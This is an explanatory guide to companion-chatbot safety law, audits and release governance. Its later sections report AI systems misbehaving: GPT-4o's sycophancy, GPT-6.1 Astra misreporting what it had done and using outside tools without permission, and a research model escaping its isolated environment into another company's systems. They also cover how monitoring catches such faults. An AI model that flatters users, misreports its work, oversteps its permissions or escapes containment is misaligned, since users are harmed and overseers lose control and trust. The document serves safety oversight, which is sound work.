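SB 1119 applies to companion chatbots. It uses the definition in SB 243, a 2025 California law, which covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. *Adam's Law*, a law firm's summary (Eichen and Leong, 2026), points out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what it was designed for. Some general-purpose chatbots therefore probably count, including the invented company's assistant, which remembers earlier conversations. The pharmacy assistant probably doesn't, because the law exempts customer service bots.

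The invented company intends its assistant for adults, but saying so in its terms of service is not enough to avoid the law. The statute, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. According to Eichen and Leong, California's proposed rules on checking ages would not accept a user's own declaration. An operator that checks ages and shuts children out only has to publish a description of how it does so.

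The act is less clear about an operator that skips age checks and protects all users as if they were children. It limits the risk assessment and audit duties to operators that allow children "once age has been determined", and this operator never determines age. Such an operator would be safer doing the assessment and audit anyway, since children can use its chatbot.

SB 243 also requires an adults-only company to maintain a protocol to stop the chatbot producing suicide or self-harm content, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish details of the protocol. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) says that from July 2027 the company must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. The invented company would therefore have to tell the public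 how it tries to handle its main hazard, even if it admitted only adults.

### The risk assessment before release

Suppose the company decides to admit teenagers. From July 2027, it must complete a risk assessment before it makes a new or substantially modified chatbot available in California. The assessment concerns four "covered harms" to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
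- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law protects;
- unlawful discrimination.

For each harm, the company must summarise the results of any evaluation. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe its methods, any tests of its own, and any child safety experts or organisations that helped it develop new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other evaluations.

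That last requirement could change what companies test. If the invented company relied entirely on VERA-MH, which scores each conversation separately, it would have to explain why it had not tested whether the assistant remembers a warning sign from a conversation the week before. A convincing explanation would be hard to write, so the company might find it easier to run the test.

The act sets no minimum number or length of conversations, no confidence level and no maximum failure rate. A company could report only 50 conversations about self-harm, far too few to support a limit like the invented company's 1 percent. The phrase "any evaluation" also leaves it unclear whether a company must test for every harm, though a company with no results for self-harm would struggle to show that it had assessed that risk.

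The company must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identified. Because this provision doesn't require the company to mitigate risks it didn't identify, a careless company has a reason not to search thoroughly for them. A reviewer should compare the assessment with the hazard log and ask about any hazard that appears only in the log.

One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, but the act doesn't define "comparable". If two apps run on the same model but only one has memory, a test of the app without memory can't show how memory affects the hazard. The company can also reuse an assessment it wrote for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

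The June draft required every operator to assess its chatbot by 1 July 2027. The final text requires an assessment only before a new or substantially modified chatbot becomes available, so a company could leave a chatbot already on the market unassessed until making a substantial modification.

Nobody outside the company automatically receives the risk assessment. The public gets a child safety policy, which outlines how the company designed the chatbot to prevent the four harms and how it responds when it detects one. A parent who reads the policy will learn that the chatbot has a crisis protocol but not how often the protocol fails in tests.

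### Behaviours that need long test conversations

SB 1119 lists 14 kinds of behaviour that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent when its chatbot talks to a child. Testers can detect some of these, such as claiming to be human or trying to diagnose an illness, with a single question. Four others depend so much on the earlier conversation that an acceptable reply to one question is almost no evidence that the chatbot avoids them.

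| Behaviour to prevent | What a useful test needs |
|---|---|
| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Several conversations with a lonely simulated teenager who has friends and family to turn to |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | Enough shared history to make the claim plausible, including saved memories |
| Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | The whole exchange, since one "brilliant" may be deserved and twenty in a row are not |
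| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | A long session that the simulated child tries several times to leave |

Other listed behaviours can occur in a single reply but are more likely after extended conversation. For example, a chatbot may have weeks of friendly conversation with a child before expressing romantic interest or asking for a purchase to keep the relationship going.

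The default time limits are a guide to how long the tests should be. Unless a parent changes them, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. At one exchange a minute, that is 60 exchanges in a session and 120 in a day, so a test of five exchanges would cover only the first five minutes. Parents can raise these limits, so the company should also test longer use.

An operator must switch memory off by default for children under 16. It can leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective guardrails against "the risk of degradation" of its child safety measures. The act mentions limits on multi-turn conversations as one possible control. To use this exception, an operator needs tests across several conversations, with memory on and off, because otherwise it has no evidence that the guardrails work.

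Memory can also protect a child. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter supporting the bill, OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. The act's definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, which probably covers short notes about earlier warning signs, such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

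The act requires tests with people only for the interface. By 1 January 2028, and every two years thereafter, an operator must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests could reveal, for instance, that teenagers never notice the crisis-line button, which a simulated user that reads only text could not show. The operator must also document its design decisions about the safety features.

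### When the audits take place

An operator needs its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases the chatbot, whichever is later, and another audit every two years after that. The operator of a chatbot released in August 2027 therefore has until 1 January 2029 for the first audit, while a chatbot released in March 2029 needs one before release.

After the first audit, an operator also needs a new audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own risk assessment concludes that the change increases the risk to children. The operator's judgement therefore determines whether an outside auditor examines the change before release. If the invented company extended the chatbot's memory for teenage users and concluded that the risk had not increased, it could release the change and wait for the next regular audit. The auditor should then check how the company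 reached that conclusion.

Many operators will need no audit before 1 January 2032. Until then, the audit section exempts any operator whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year, regardless of how many children use its chatbot or how risky the chatbot is. A small company with a companion app popular among 14-year-olds would still have to write risk assessments, but no outsider would have to check them before 2032.

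### Which of the two audit sections applies

The act contains two versions of its audit section, section 21814, because the legislature didn't yet know whether AB 1405, a bill to create a registry of AI auditors, would pass. The version that applies if AB 1405 is not in place by 1 January 2027 requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version, which applies if AB 1405 is chaptered (formally recorded as law) and takes effect by that date, does not require this certification.

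The version without the perjury clause should be the one that operates. The state chaptered AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under *Government Code section 9600* (Public.law), an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after 90 days have passed from its enactment. The 90 days end on 8 December, so AB 1405 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the last day that satisfies the condition.

SB 1119's condition refers to when AB 1405 "takes effect", so it shouldn't matter that auditors don't have to register until 2029. Capitol Weekly explains that a California statute's effective date is different from its operative date, when people have to start following it. This reading is still untested, since neither act is in effect yet. The summary at the top of SB 1119 also still describes the perjury clause, which could mislead anyone who doesn't read as far as the two sections.

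The operating version also omits requirements to list the people who worked on the audit, describe the methods, and disclose conflicts of interest, as well as detailed rules on independence. AB 1405's rules for auditors make up for some of this, although in CalMatters' text of that law, the auditor's signed statement isn't made under penalty of perjury.

Auditors hired in 2028 may not be bound by AB 1405's independence rules. The rules apply to registered auditors, and the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Large operators must finish their first audits by the same date, so many will probably hire auditors before registration is compulsory. For those audits, SB 1119 requires only an "independent third-party auditor" and doesn't define independence. A company that wants customers to trust its first audit could write AB 1405's rules into the auditor's contract.

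### What the audit report contains and who sees it

The auditor reports on whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices that comply with the act. The report must include:

- the policies and practices meant to meet each requirement;
- the measures taken against risks of covered harm, with documentation of the tests of how well they work;
- the internal controls for child safety features, prohibited behaviours, advertising and personal data;
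- any material departures from the act, with an explanation;
- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including whether senior staff have responsibility for them and the power to act.

The audit mostly checks procedures, but it also covers the documentation of tests, which would include the invented company's 1,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts. The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any of them or check the grader's error rate, so the company should request that work separately if it wants its failure rate confirmed.

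The auditor may see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect trade secrets, privacy or security, the operator may forbid copying, restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. These limits could make regrading hundreds of transcripts difficult, so the auditor and operator should agree on a workable arrangement before the audit begins.

The operator sends the Attorney General a summary of the findings within 30 business days of receiving the report. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but again not under penalty of perjury. The operator also posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause, and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains what it withheld. The full report stays confidential, although the Attorney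 General may use it for enforcement.

The operator must keep the unredacted report, and the documents the auditor needed, for as long as the chatbot is deployed plus five years. This retention period does not apply to an exempt operator's risk assessments because the rule is in the audit section. Keeping them just as long would still be sensible, since a prosecutor may later ask what the company knew when it released a version.

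A separate rule applies when an operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves based on conversations with the chatbot. The operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form that it can export. They would be valuable evidence for the hazard log because they show what a real user wrote before the danger became obvious.

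Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a prosecutor showed that a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm caused by violations of certain duties, which include the crisis protocol, default settings and prohibited behaviours but not the risk assessment.

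### The Chamber of Commerce coalition's objections

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The coalition's April letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), addressed the 25 March draft. A June letter, CalChamber (2026), addressed the 27 April draft of AB 2023, a parallel bill. The legislature later changed much of what CalChamber criticised in both letters, so quoting them as objections to the final law would be misleading.

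The coalition's objection about emotional harm is the one that still applies most clearly. It argued that auditors and courts would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react, without knowing where ordinary loneliness or embarrassment ends and severe harm begins. The final act keeps this category of harm and gives no examples to separate the two. Testers will have the same problem, because a grader can't count failures without a definition of failure. Narrow grading questions would help, as they did with VERA-MH, but two companies may still define severe harm differently.

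The coalition complained that audits were expensive, that there were too few qualified auditors and that clear standards were lacking. CalChamber said companies audited under the EU's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on fees and had to go straight from one audit to the next. The final act requires audits every two years instead of every year. It also specifies what the audit report must contain, where earlier drafts left rules to the Attorney General, and drops a provision that would have let researchers see audit material.

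In June, CalChamber suggested requiring audits only after credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations. This would save money, but such evidence might not appear until a child had been hurt. An earlier audit could reveal that a company's tests never included a teenager who refuses help.

The coalition did better with its objections to annual risk assessments. It asked for new assessments only after a material change, and the final act requires almost exactly that. The legislature also removed an earlier draft's requirement for data from actual use, which a company can't have for a chatbot it hasn't released. It limited the duty to mitigate to risks identified in the assessment and removed the explicit right to punitive damages.

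The wording on flattery changed too. A June draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the coalition found this wording subjective. The final text refers instead to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". That is easier to grade, but two people reading the same transcript could still disagree about how much praise a teenager's essay deserves.

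TechNet, another trade association, objected that the June draft overlapped with SB 243, for example by setting two different standards for reminding children that they are talking to an AI. The final act repeals SB 243's separate rules for minors. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said audits would be disproportionately expensive for them. The revenue exemption largely addresses this concern until 2032. OpenAI supported the final bill, including its audits, but its size means it can afford them more easily than most companies.

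### Health chatbots in England and the US

England's rules for health software come closer to requiring the safety case described in earlier sections. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it, such as an NHS trust. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report, and name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who is responsible for the clinical risk work and approves its main documents.

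The two reports cover different risks. For a voice agent like Hinata, which phones patients after eye surgery, the manufacturer would record the hazard that the agent mishears "flashing lights", and the trust would record the hazard that a call it flags on Friday evening goes unreviewed until Monday. If either organisation left its report to the other, a patient could lose their sight even if the speech recognition worked.

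The 2018 versions of both standards were still in force in 2025, but NHS England was reviewing them, so a supplier should confirm the current text before starting work. The standards cover software used to provide health and care services, so they do not protect a person who talks to a general-purpose assistant at home.

In the US, a chatbot can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent partly from a company's advertising, so a disclaimer doesn't help a company that elsewhere promises to treat depression. The agency leaves many low-risk wellness products alone.

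In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental health condition. The committee considered what evidence the maker of a hypothetical therapy chatbot should provide before release, and how the maker should monitor the chatbot afterwards. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the meeting changed no rules.

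SB 1119 requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the company designed the chatbot for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company that wants to offer therapy to teenagers therefore has to deal with the FDA first. The invented company rules out therapy, so it needs to test whether its assistant stays within that limit when a user describes symptoms for an hour.

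### Developers of the largest models

Separate rules apply to companies that build the most capable models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a model report when they release such a model. The report must justify accepting the remaining systemic risks, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

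This justification resembles a safety case much more closely than SB 1119's risk assessment does. California's assessment records results, methods and mitigations, but the act does not require the operator to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The invented company could follow the EU approach by adding a page that explains why a 1 percent limit is good enough and what would invalidate that explanation.

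California's SB 53 has imposed risk-governance duties on frontier developers since 1 January 2026, according to Pillsbury. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) notes that the law focuses on very large models and puts no obligations on deployers, the companies that build products on those models.

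New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

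If the invented company buys its model from one of these developers, it can read the published framework and ask for any audit findings, but these will mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

### Who must record what

| Who | What to record | By when | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any companion chatbot operator, under SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm protocol; annual report | Protocol since January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Public; Office of Suicide Prevention |
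| Operator that excludes children, under SB 1119 | How it checks ages | From July 2027 | Public |
| Operator that allows children, under SB 1119 | Risk assessment and mitigations | From July 2027, before each new or substantially modified release | Auditor, if the operator needs an audit |
| Same operator | Child safety policy | From July 2027, kept up to date | Public |
| Same operator | Interface tests and design decisions | By January 2028, then every two years | Auditor, if the operator needs an audit |
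| Same operator | Conversations linked to serious self-harm or an imminent threat | Kept for at least three years | No routine recipient |
| Same operator, unless exempt by revenue until 2032 | Child safety audit report | By January 2029 or before first release, if later; then every two years and before a riskier modification | Summaries to the Attorney General and public; full report to the Attorney General for cause |
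| Health software manufacturer in England, under DCB0129 | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Before release, then updated for changes | Organisation using the software |
| NHS organisation, under DCB0160 | Hazard log and safety case report for local use | Before the software goes live | Its clinical safety officer and managers |
| Maker of a US medical device that needs FDA authorisation | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Before marketing | FDA |
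| Signatory of the EU code's safety chapter | Model report with a justification for release | By release | EU AI Office |
| Large frontier developer, under SB 53 | Risk framework; critical incidents | Since January 2026; incidents within 15 days | Public sees the framework; state receives incident reports |
| Large frontier developer, under RAISE | Safety framework; critical incidents | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Public sees the framework; state receives incident reports |
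| Large frontier developer, under Illinois's SB 315 | Evidence for an annual independent audit | From 2028 | Independent auditor |

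## Signing off a release and deciding when to reopen it

Laws and standards specify what a company should document, but they mostly leave the release decision to the company. The invented company now has a hazard log, a clean test, a safety case with eight open doubts and an auditor's report. Somebody has to read all of this and decide whether to release the assistant, in what form and to whom.

### Who should decide

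One named person should make the decision, because a committee can approve a release without any of its members feeling responsible. That person needs the power to stop the launch, money for more tests, and enough understanding of the system to challenge the safety case.

The decision-maker needs to hear from the developers, the testers and the head of sales, but none of them should be able to approve the release alone. The developers know the system best, but after months of work they tend to see each failure as something they can fix next week. The testers chose the scenarios and the grader, so they would be judging their own work. The head of sales may have promised customers a date.

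Stopping a release should also be easier than approving one. In the invented company, any tester or clinician can delay the launch for three working days by giving a reason in writing. To approve it, the chief executive and an outside clinician, whose fee doesn't depend on the decision, must both agree. The clinician's role resembles that of the clinical safety officer for health software in England. If the two disagree, a non-executive director decides.

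Blocking a release is sometimes the less safe choice. Suppose the current version mishandles 3 percent of disclosures and the new one 1.5 percent. The new version exceeds the 1 percent limit, but with 1,000 disclosures a month, each month of delay leads to 15 more mishandled disclosures. The decision-maker then has to consider whether the current version should stay available.

### Release bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

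At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee is an important check because the advisers work for the leaders they advise, but it can only help if it hears about a disagreement before the launch.

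*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters because an advisory group depends on the people who do the underlying analysis, and those people need some independence from the launch.

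OpenAI has also started to bring in outside assessors. It announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. These assessors can give the decision-makers an independent view but don't make the decision.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. They must share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The 2026 versions added Risk Reports and external review.

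Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels cannot go to general release until a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, finds the safety case adequate. This is the closest of the three to the process described in earlier sections, although the reviewers are still Google employees.

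METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. But the policies mainly concern catastrophic risks, so this oversight may never cover a chatbot that flatters people or mishandles a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. A company therefore needs a separate process for such problems.

### The options and the evidence for each

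| Decision | Evidence that suits it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The finished product meets every criterion, and monitoring can catch the remaining problems | The tests missed something, and everyone meets it at once |
| Limit users or features | The failures or gaps concern one feature or group that the company can really exclude | The restriction creates a product that nobody has tested |
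| Release in stages | The tests went well, but the team doubts that they reflect real users | The company widens access on a fixed date, whatever it has learned |
| Delay | The system missed a criterion, two results conflict, or a short test could settle a serious doubt | Users stay on an older version with faults of its own |
| Withdraw | Failures in real use exceed the limit, or a single failure is grave enough | The company has no working older version to return to |

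OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a release with conditions. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model's release. Because the approval depends on those safeguards, it should lapse if they stop working.

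A company can also stage a release by customer. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to do this with GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually, because of security concerns. This approach suits a risk that depends on who the customer is, but it would do little for the invented company, which can't tell in advance which users will have a crisis.

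The invented company can instead release to a random share of users, but a small share, like a small field trial, may produce too few disclosures to reveal failures. If the company saw ten disclosures a month and the assistant mishandled 5 percent of them, it would have only a 40 percent chance of seeing a failure in a month. For a 95 percent chance, it needs 59 disclosures, or about 59,000 conversations. It should therefore widen access after reviewing a set number of disclosures rather than after a set number of weeks.

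### Missed criteria and conflicting results

A missed criterion can mean that the system is unsafe or that the test was too small. One failure in 300 independent conversations is an observed rate of 0.33 percent, with an upper bound of about 1.6 percent. The assistant has missed its 1 percent limit, but its true rate may well be below that limit, and a larger test could show whether it is, if the team planned for one. With 90 failures in 3,000 conversations, even the lower bound is about 2.5 percent, so more testing won't help and the team has to fix the assistant.

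The decision-maker may have a good reason to release a system that missed its criterion, for instance because the version already in use is much worse. The record should then show an exception, with the reasons and the name of the person who granted it. Raising the limit instead, say from 1 to 2 percent, would hide the exception from the auditor and from whoever approves the next release.

When test results conflict, the team should find out why, because averaging them can hide the problem. Suppose simulated users find no failures in 1,000 conversations, but clinicians playing users find three in 60. Pooling the results gives a reassuring failure rate of 0.28 percent. But even if the true rate in the clinicians' conversations were 1 percent, three or more failures would turn up only about 2 percent of the time. The clinicians are probably doing something that the simulated users don't, such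 as changing the subject after a hint. The team should read the three transcripts, write similar scenarios and delay the release until it has the results of testing them.

### The April 2025 release of GPT-4o

A release decision is hardest when the test results are good but an expert thinks something is wrong. OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

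#### How the model became sycophantic

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

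Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

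Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

#### What the tests and the testers found

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and most of the results looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch. These mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the process.

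The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version.

In-house experts also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

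OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective comments alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval in the A/B test provided almost no evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. The company had partly trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test. People who enjoy flattery in training data will probably enjoy it in a test too, so the model was likely to do well whether or not it was sycophantic. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence from a different source.

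#### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could respond quickly because it still had the older version ready. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version in the few days it was live. Releasing it to a small share of users, with someone reading its responses for changes in behaviour as well as counting ratings, might have exposed far fewer people.

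#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to give expert checks more weight and to treat behaviour problems, including those with deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and comment on them.

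Because the company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, it hadn't announced it and had given too little detail in the release notes. It then promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. Its conclusion that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" applies to any company that combines several harmless-looking changes after testing them only one at a time.

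### Acting on an expert's unease

OpenAI described its choice as launching or withholding the update, but it could also have delayed for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed. A team can ask its testers to mark the replies that felt wrong, then look for what those replies have in common. The team might find that the new version praises a user's plan to stop taking medication, while the old one asks whether the user has talked to a doctor. It can then write 50 messages in which a user is mistaken or about to do something rash, and compare how the two versions reply.

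The testers should compare the replies without knowing which version wrote which. If a tester reads 20 pairs and finds the new version's reply worse for the user in 15 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a tester who was guessing would pick the new version 15 or more times only about 2 percent of the time. If the tester picks the new version as worse only ten times, the original worry may have come from knowing that something had changed.

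Experts are often uneasy about anything new, so a company that let every vague worry block a launch would never release an improvement. A short delay with a fixed end is a reasonable compromise. If the testers still can't explain the problem by then, the decision-maker can record it as an unresolved concern and release to a small group first.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model because of its behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

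In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, Zeff (2026) describes a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the version before it in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

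The improvement and the second fault may be closely related. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A single score for completed tasks would have rewarded both. A company therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of failure, so that a gain in one area can't offset a loss in another.

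Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on making future models safer. Zeff's account fits later events better, since the next version OpenAI released, in November, was GPT-6.2 Astra.

Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but now deception helped to stop a launch. This suggests that the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update had some effect. One decision is limited evidence, however, and OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. The decision followed a summer of incidents involving AI systems and came the day before company leaders met President Trump in Washington. Outsiders also can't learn much from the phrase "the bar" unless they know what the limit was and when the company set it.

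#### The requirements published in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's stricter process on 18 November, after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into another company's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the rules. A model passes through three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

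At OpenAI, a model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before it leaves the research stage. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and others replay employees' past coding sessions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also uses outside testers and reviews the warnings its monitoring raised while employees were using the model.

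The employee stage is a sensible addition because it produces evidence from real work before public release. It suits some hazards better than others. Employees who use a model to write code will soon notice if it deletes files without asking, but few people would tell a tool at work that they are thinking about suicide, so the invented company would need other evidence for its main hazard.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for making some decisions much earlier, by requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI doesn't yet claim to write them to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

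### Keeping an approval valid

Approval of a release depends on predictions about how people will use the product and how often it will fail. The company can check these predictions after release.

#### Reading live conversations

The invented company's software flags conversations that may contain a disclosure, and clinicians read some of them. The clinicians also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because software that misses indirect hints in tests will also miss them in monitoring. If the company expects 1,000 disclosures a month and the software finds 300, the software may have missed some, so the company shouldn't assume that users made fewer disclosures than expected.

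The more disclosures the clinicians read, the sooner they are likely to notice a problem. Suppose they read 100 a month and raise an alarm if they find at least four failures. At the accepted failure rate of 1 percent, they would raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. But if the true rate rose to 3 percent, they would have only a 35 percent chance of noticing in any given month. It would take them almost three months on average, and by then about 85 people would have received a bad response. If they read 500 a month and raised the alarm at 11 failures, they would have an almost 90 percent chance of noticing the same rise in the first month.

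Monitoring also has to lead to action. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring caught a model in training sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. A chatbot company should run drills at night and on a weekend to time its own response.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose hidden faults, because each method has gaps. Monitoring also adds computing overhead, about 20 percent for the system OpenAI introduced in the summer, according to Constantin.

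#### Privacy limits

Conversations about suicide are among the most private that a company can hold, and reading them can cause harm. Removing names helps only a little, because a user who describes a divorce, a job and a small town may still be easy to identify. The company should tell users that trained staff may read some conversations, restrict access to those staff, log every time they open a transcript, and delete the copies after a fixed period.

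These limits also affect the evidence. If users can opt out of review, the observed failure rate describes only those who stayed in. People who know someone may be reading might only hint at their thoughts or say nothing. If the company sells a version whose conversations it never stores, it can't monitor that version, and approval for those customers has to rest on tests and whatever they report.

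#### Comparing predictions with results

Predicted and observed failure rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of failure and the same denominator. Clinicians should also regrade some test conversations alongside the real ones, in case their grading has become stricter or more lenient.

If the observed rate is well above the prediction, something in the safety case is wrong. Perhaps the supplier changed the model, in which case rolling back the latest update may fix the problem. If instead real users are harder to help than simulated ones, a rollback may not fix it, and every earlier approval that relied on the same simulated users is also in doubt.

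#### Incident reports

A monthly failure rate can miss rare failures and reveal serious ones too late. Users, relatives, clinicians and staff need an easy way to report these failures, and someone has to add each credible report to the hazard log. Logging the first complaint about Tessa might have led testers to the later problem.

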